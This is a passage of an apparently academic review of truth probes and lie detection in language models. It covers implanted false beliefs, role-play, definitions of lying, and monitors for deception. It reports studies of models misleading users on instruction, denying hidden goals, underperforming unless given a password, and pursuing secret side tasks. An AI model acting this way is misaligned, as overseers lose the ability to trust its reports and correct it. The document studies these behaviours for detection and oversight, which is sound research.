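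### Uniformity across tasks

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether a model has one truth direction or many, but they varied different things:

| Study | What the probe predicts | What changes between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | whether a given statement or answer is true | logical form, then statements to questions |
| Poulis and colleagues | whether a given statement is true | number of steps needed to check it, instructions in the prompt |
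| Azizian and colleagues | whether the model's own answer is right | type of task, from trivia to biology and mathematics |

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred well between sets of factual questions but poorly between factual questions and biology or mathematics questions. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the directions for two of the factual sets had one above 0.7. The more similar two directions were, the better the probes transferred (a correlation of 0.59). Neither a probe trained on all six other sets nor any weighted sum of those sets' directions matched a probe trained on the target set.

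"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for directions with a cosine just below 0.5, which are about 60 degrees apart. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of these hidden states would usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. The failures of transfer are real, but they are weaker evidence about belief than the title suggests, because these probes learned to mark a model's sincere mistakes as wrong, which a belief probe should not do. A model could represent its beliefs the same way across subjects even if the signs of a likely mistake differed between biology and arithmetic.

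Poulis and colleagues tested only the truth of given statements and varied how much work it took to check them. Some statements about cities required recalling one or two facts, and others required counting, such as the statement that exactly two of five cities are in Germany. Arithmetic statements had one to three operations.

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This transfer is good evidence of uniformity because the two subjects share little vocabulary. Probes transferred poorly to harder statements, however. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on statements with two arithmetic operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three.

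These failures don't necessarily mean that the model represents its beliefs in different ways. The model may have no belief yet when it reaches the full stop, just as most people have no belief about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 until they work it out. Poulis and colleagues did not check what the models would have answered, and the harder statements were also longer. On the lists of five, however, the score of 0.82 shows that the states held information about truth that the simpler probe did not detect.

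A probe with only two classes has no good way to show that a model lacks a view. For a statement that an invented town lies in Peru, a score near 0.5 might mean uncertainty, no opinion, or an input unlike anything in the training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which Poulis and colleagues cite, rejects two classes in favor of a design with more, so that a statement can also be neither true nor false for the model. Every test of uniformity on unfamiliar subjects needs to allow for a lack of belief as well as disbelief, as this design does.

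Instructions also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. With the question, probes trained on single sums reached an AUROC of 1.0 on these facts, and those trained on two operations reached 0.96. A model may assess a statement differently when prompted to judge it. If so, a single direction for belief would be easier to find in answers to questions than in plain text.

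*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on one task transferred badly to others, but that training on over 40 datasets improved transfer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the input statements and tested truth probes at the layer that had worked best for the originals. It found that the probes depend on a superficial resemblance to familiar text.

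### Whether models use the direction

Marks and Tegmark provided the main early evidence that models use truth directions. They swapped hidden states between inputs to find the ones that influence a model's answers, then intervened on these states along truth directions. Bao and colleagues describe the directions computed from differences of averages as "highly causal". *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that Li and colleagues (2023) steered a model along directions associated with truthful answers and raised its score to 65% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular errors.

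Tiwari and colleagues later erased a truth direction, and this too changed some of a model's true-or-false answers. These experiments show that truth directions can affect what a model says about truth, but not that the model reasons from the same states when it gives advice or makes a plan, as a believer would. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Poulis and colleagues tested whether a model uses its truth directions.

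### Implanted facts

Researchers can also change what a model treats as true and see whether the truth direction changes with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were invented events, set either before or after the model's training data ended. Others were subtle technical errors, for instance about the chemistry of Roman concrete. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

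The researchers compared three ways of getting a model to treat a false fact as true. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that a language model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second edited specific parts of the model's weights. The third fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

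Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false facts in tasks that did not mention them. One such task was to write code for a smart oven, which tested the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When another model argued against a false fact for four turns, or the prompt included an instruction to answer from first principles, the prompted model often gave the fact up. The model fine-tuned on synthetic documents usually kept it, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. Editing the weights performed poorly in all of these tests.

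An ordinary truth probe did not distinguish false claims that the model would soon abandon from those it would defend. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on general-knowledge questions and counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false fact as true and the correct one as false. By this standard, both prompting and synthetic documents succeeded with most facts. One would expect this result if the probe's direction marks whatever the current text treats as true.

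Slocum and colleagues infer that the prompted model's underlying belief had not changed, because the model gave up the claim under pressure. That is plausible, but a person who had read one notice about cakes might sincerely believe it and still change their mind after a good argument. Resisting every argument does not show belief either. The fine-tuned model was also inconsistent, which a test of resistance alone would not reveal. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

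In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to pick out the false facts among these 40 and 20 others they had not implanted, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about invented earlier events.

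A probe can detect an implanted false fact without showing that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used to implant facts contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seems. It also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios, which suggests more strongly that the model treated the false facts as suppositions. Implanting true facts in the same way helps control for the effect of synthetic text, but not for differences in tone between documents about true and false facts.

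The same sentence can score differently after a fact is implanted, so this test separates belief from the plausibility of the sentence's wording. But training on thousands of supporting documents should raise both belief in the sentence and the probability the model assigns to it, so the test can't distinguish between those two. The implanted facts that went undetected were also the ones that had seemed most plausible before training.

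### Historical characters

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates whether a statement is true from whether a character would accept it. The researchers had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and wrote two kinds of false statement for each. The character would have accepted the era-believed statements, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected the era-false statements, which cover similar topics. A probe that tracked only modern truth should score both kinds about equally.

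They compared several ways of producing a character, from a prompt to Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's accounts of itself. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The probe's scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

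| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rise in score for emergent misalignment covers false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover all 13 categories of statement. The paper reports the 0.12 at layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. The evidence from layer 56 is sounder. There, Open Character Training raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.20 more than those of era-false ones.

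Models trained on examples answered 98% of questions about who they were in character, but rarely defended the character's false beliefs. They defended claims that were true both in the character's time and now 65% of the time, so they weren't giving way to every challenge. In this case, the probe results and the behaviour both indicate that the model was mostly playing a part. The models were more likely to defend individual statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

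Open Character Training made the model as ready to defend its claims as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe's score less than half as much. A dispositionalist could say that this model had largely acquired the character's beliefs, whatever the probe's score. But defending a claim is also an imperfect measure of belief. The misaligned Llama model defended harmful falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), which looks as much like stubbornness about certain subjects as like belief.

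Endorsement affected the truth scores but does not explain them on its own. With every method of producing a character, the scores of era-believed statements rose more, or fell less, than those of era-false statements. But a direction that separated the two kinds of statement was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

The study is less successful at ruling out plausibility as an explanation. After the model was trained on examples, era-believed statements scored 0.43, up 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model learned any character. A modern model presumably does not believe in the aether, yet these statements scored more than a third of the way from false to true. Old scientific theories sound more plausible than random falsehoods and appear in many books.

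The character prompts in this study hardly changed the truth scores, but the prompts in Slocum and colleagues' experiment reversed them. One likely reason is that their prompts argued for the false fact, while the character prompts described a person's identity, era and manner of speaking. If so, the direction responds more to what a text asserts than to who is supposed to be speaking. The two studies also scored their probes differently, so a direct comparison would need to test both kinds of prompt with the same probe and claims.

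### Where the criteria are met

Truth directions meet the accuracy criterion best for short statements about well-known facts, in the middle or later layers of models from Llama-3.1-8B upwards. In Llama-2-7B and LLaMA 30b, directions that worked on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed the negation test on all six topics, but the standard was lenient. It is still unclear whether truth directions are coherent under "and" and "or", because a direction that only tracked the number of true parts in a statement would also pass the existing tests.

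Uniformity holds between simple facts and single sums in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but fails for counting and longer arithmetic, where the model may have no belief to find. The evidence that models use these directions comes mostly from answers about what is true, and the direct interventions did not test advice or planning. A high probe score could arise because a claim is plausible, widely repeated or asserted in the prompt, rather than because the model believes it. The largest Llama model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models.

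## Honesty, lying and the cost of misreading a probe

Even a probe that read a model's beliefs perfectly could not detect lies on its own. Lying requires a statement as well as a belief, and on the traditional account it also requires an intention to mislead. Anyone who uses a truth probe to accuse a model of lying therefore relies on uncertain claims about truth directions, and on further assumptions about whether the model was asserting something and intended to mislead.

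### Truthfulness, honesty, lying and deception

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the speaker thinks is most likely. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report a player offside and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful.

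The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner called Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. By this definition Ibbieta has lied, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

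Deception usually means intentionally causing a false belief. It doesn't require a lie or even words, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of a feint in sport. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) discusses a court hearing in which an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

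Several philosophers have argued that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, according to *Lying and Deception*. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, an Anthropic study, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model writes "Toronto", it has lied by their definition, though it probably misled nobody.

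| Case | True | Believed by the speaker | Meant to mislead | Lie, if intention is required | Lie, if disbelief is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The referee's call | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Ibbieta's statement | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bronston's reply | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Toronto" on request | no | no | no | no | yes |

A perfect truth probe would flag the referee's call, while a perfect belief probe would flag Ibbieta's statement. Both would flag "Toronto", and neither would flag Bronston's reply.

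### What a claim of lying adds to a probe score

To say that a model lied when it wrote p, we have to show that it asserted p and believed not-p. On the traditional definition, we also have to show that it intended someone to believe p.

The text usually, but not always, shows whether the model asserted p. Wang and colleagues mention the sentence "Harry Potter is a teenage wizard", which is true in the books but false in the real world. A probe could help if it distinguished asserting from supposing or playing a role, but no one has shown that truth probes do this reliably.

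A truth probe bears most directly on belief, provided that its score doesn't merely track plausibility or what the prompt asserts. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even if the model generally knows better but is confused at that moment. They chose this definition because it covers exactly those false statements whose falsehood someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone. But while the model is confused, its hidden states may contain no sign that the statement is false, so even a perfect probe would miss the lie. They suggest that detection may require first getting the model to consider whether the statement is true.

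A truth probe provides no evidence of an intention to mislead. Berger proposes probes for what a model takes its listener to believe. A reply would then count as deceptive if the model represents it as causing a false belief. This test could classify Bronston's reply as deceptive. But a doctor may foresee that a patient will misunderstand a technical term without wanting that to happen. To show intention, researchers would also need evidence that the model chose its reply because it would cause the false belief. For instance, they could change the model's representation of what the listener will conclude and see whether it chooses a different reply.

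### Misleading truths

Berger tested whether models can mislead without saying anything false, and whether truth probes detect it. The test has 97 questions based on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, each with an honest reply, a false one, and a misleading one that is not false. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

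When Berger told the models to deceive without lying and showed them two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading reply 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, fewer than the 32 expected by chance.

Berger then trained truth probes on other statements from the same collection, either alone or as answers to questions in short dialogues, and applied them to the three kinds of reply:

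| Model | Training data | Misleading replies flagged | False replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | statements | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | dialogues | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | statements | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | dialogues | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | statements | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | dialogues | 82% | 65% | 19% |

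All three probes trained on single statements flagged false replies significantly more often than misleading ones. Of the probes trained on dialogues, only Gemma's did. Mistral's dialogue probe was just 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements, so its results are weak evidence.

Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. A simpler explanation is that the misleading replies don't answer the question. A probe that has learned to recognise correct answers might flag any other reply, which could be tested with a true remark about where hippos live that isn't misleading. The misleading replies are also true, so a truth probe makes an error whenever it flags one. The experiment doesn't show anything about the models' intentions either, because they were only reading ready-made replies when Berger probed them. Berger grants that even the models'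 own choices may have been reflexes or role-play.

A lie detector can still help against misleading truths if someone asks a direct question. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss account in his own name, Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) suggests using a detector of known falsehoods this way.

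### Labels that presuppose beliefs and goals

To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues' central point is that such labels depend on assumptions about what a model believes and wants. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

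Role-play makes it harder to label replies as honest or dishonest. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. If it was writing fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

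A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. Gemini might instead have been following the first prompt very persistently, though the different result with "pretend" is some evidence against this.

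Researchers who look for known falsehoods instead of deception don't have to establish what the model intends, but they still have to establish what it believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This rules out most cases of ignorance, but it assumes that the instruction doesn't change the model's belief. A model that gives a wrong answer because it was told to may also be closer to the "Toronto" case than to Ibbieta.

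Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set out three grounds, any of which is enough for them to say that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output.
- The model says it when researchers remove the pressure to deny it.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

These tests are reasonable, but they amount to an operational definition. Researchers can use the first to label a transcript without examining the model, so a probe trained on those labels might learn to detect contradictions with the conversation instead of disbelief.

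### Asking the model and probing it

Wang and colleagues compared ways of detecting lies in five settings where Claude models made statements they seemed to know were false. In one, a model followed secret instructions written in a simple cipher and denied knowing about them. Showing a model its own statements and asking whether they were false gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which reached 0.88, was to fine-tune the model on examples of honest replies to prompts that encouraged dishonesty before asking it to judge the statements.

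Truth probes did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests, which were mainly on Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained a probe on replies given under instructions to be honest or dishonest and tested it on role-play transcripts, where its AUROC was 0.696. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 for a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Using only the last token and trying many layers and settings raised the AUROC to 0.816. The probes also did poorly on a model that was hiding a goal. Wang and colleagues then dropped the method, so there is no average for probes across all five settings to compare with 0.82.

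They warn that probes might do better with more development. In one setting, a model gave wrong multiple-choice answers to users with harmful aims, and a single sparse-autoencoder feature for correct answers perfectly separated its lies from its honest replies. The hidden states there contained enough information to tell the two apart, even though the general truth probes had fallen short elsewhere.

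Some of the labels in this study are uncertain. One model solved mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. To check whether it knew that its solutions were wrong, Wang and colleagues had it write the user's next message. These messages led to an admission of error for 77% of the wrong solutions, but also for 40% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues accept that the model may have believed some of its wrong answers.

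Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more success with larger probes that read many layers and tokens. They trained these on 163,016 transcripts, mostly labelled from evidence in the conversation. They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models' denials matched, so the visible text could not have revealed the difference.

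This is strong evidence that the hidden states differed in a relevant way. But they may have differed because training had made the goal familiar to one model, not because that model disbelieved its denial. A good check is to have both models admit to the goal. The admission is true for the model that has the goal and false for the other, so the ranking of the two models' scores should reverse if the probe measures falsehood, but not if it measures familiarity.

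### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

Friedl and colleagues examine whether training could make lie detection unnecessary. They study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and the engineer's judgements are always right during training. The system can earn the full reward either by honestly giving its own best guess or by predicting what the engineer would say, so training does not favour the honest policy. If the system later finds a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, it will answer "incorrect" under the honest policy and "correct" under the other.

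The main theorem generalises this case. It applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. The method may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Under a second theorem, if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. This is nearly true by definition, because a system counts as capable only if it gets the highest possible reward, and here it gets reward by agreeing with the evaluator.

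The proofs represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of the world. They assume that the system and its developers think in terms of the same variables, that questions refer to these variables unambiguously, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. The second theorem also requires, among other technical conditions, that the system's answers affect its reward but nothing else that the reward depends on. An honest answer is a single best guess, so the results don't cover reports of credence.

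The main theorem is only that such training may fail to produce honesty. It leaves room for methods that examine the system's internal states and so don't treat an honest system and a simulator alike. A truth probe may not be such a method, because a probe trained on the engineer's correct judgements could learn what the engineer would say instead of what the system believes, just as a truth probe can learn common opinion. Its accuracy on those judgements can't show which it has learned.

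### False accusations, false assurance and discarded signals

Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, 1% of all replies are lies, and every label is right. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are lies, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest replies. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

On a benchmark where half the replies are lies, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. So even if a detector does well on a benchmark, a single alarm in ordinary use isn't proof of a lie.

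A false-alarm rate of 5% is plausible. Most of Wang and colleagues' prompted classifiers flagged about 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary requests, although some of those replies did contain errors. The rate also depends on whether researchers set the threshold by the share of tokens or the share of replies that exceed it, since the two can be very different. *Did you lie?* (2026) could reproduce Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results only by copying an apparent discrepancy in their code, which set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, not 1% of replies.

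If a probe wrongly flags a model as lying, developers might retrain it to correct dishonesty when it was only misinformed, or stop using it when it had done nothing wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that there needs to be evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before anyone relies on it for a decision as serious as pausing deployment.

A probe that raises no alarm can also mislead. If the detector in the example catches 90% of the lies that actually occur, it passes 9,415 replies, of which 10 are lies, or about one in a thousand. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models, but these figures combine instructed and spontaneous deception. The paper's detector separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely picked out spontaneous deception. If the detector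 in the example caught only 10% of lies, it would pass 90 of the 100, and lies would make up 0.95% of the replies it passed, almost the same as the 1% among all replies.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a useful score because the model may have no beliefs or intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes to monitor agents that carried out tasks with software tools. Some of the agents had been instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". On one set of scenarios, their best probe identified side-task steps with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The gap is small, and the comparison left out some commercial models because they blocked too many requests.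 But the probe was far cheaper to run, which would make it useful even if nobody could say whether the agents had lied.

A detector can be useful as a first filter even if only 15% of its alarms are correct. Suppose a second check with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged replies, and its errors were independent of the first detector's. About 81 lies and 25 honest replies would still be flagged, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two probes trained on the same data would probably share many errors, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence.

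### Prediction without claims about the mind

Smith and colleagues mention the option of leaving mental states out and detecting, for instance, any false statement a model makes, whatever it believes. The advantage is that people can often check such labels directly. They need no theory of belief to establish that an answer was wrong, or that a step served a task nobody had requested. They can then measure how often the probe's score is right and weigh the harm its errors would do, as with a probe used to decide when a model should check a question's premise.

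A probe's success at detecting instructed deception is weak evidence that it can detect spontaneous deception, unless both affect the hidden states in the same way. Researchers can test the probe on labelled examples of spontaneous deception, but to label them they must decide what the model believed and intended. Without such examples, they need another reason to think that the probe's score tracks something common to both kinds of deception.

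People also can't check a probe's predictions about things they can't judge, such as whether code contains a bug too subtle for any available engineer to find. If the probe and an engineer disagree about such code, the probe's record on easier code doesn't show which of them to trust. It would help to know that the probe reads the model's own assessment, but establishing that requires evidence other than the probe's record.

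The right response to a false statement may also depend on why the model made it. If the error comes from bad information, developers can correct the information, but if the model is hiding something, they need to find out what and why. A probe that predicts only whether a statement is false would give both cases the same score.
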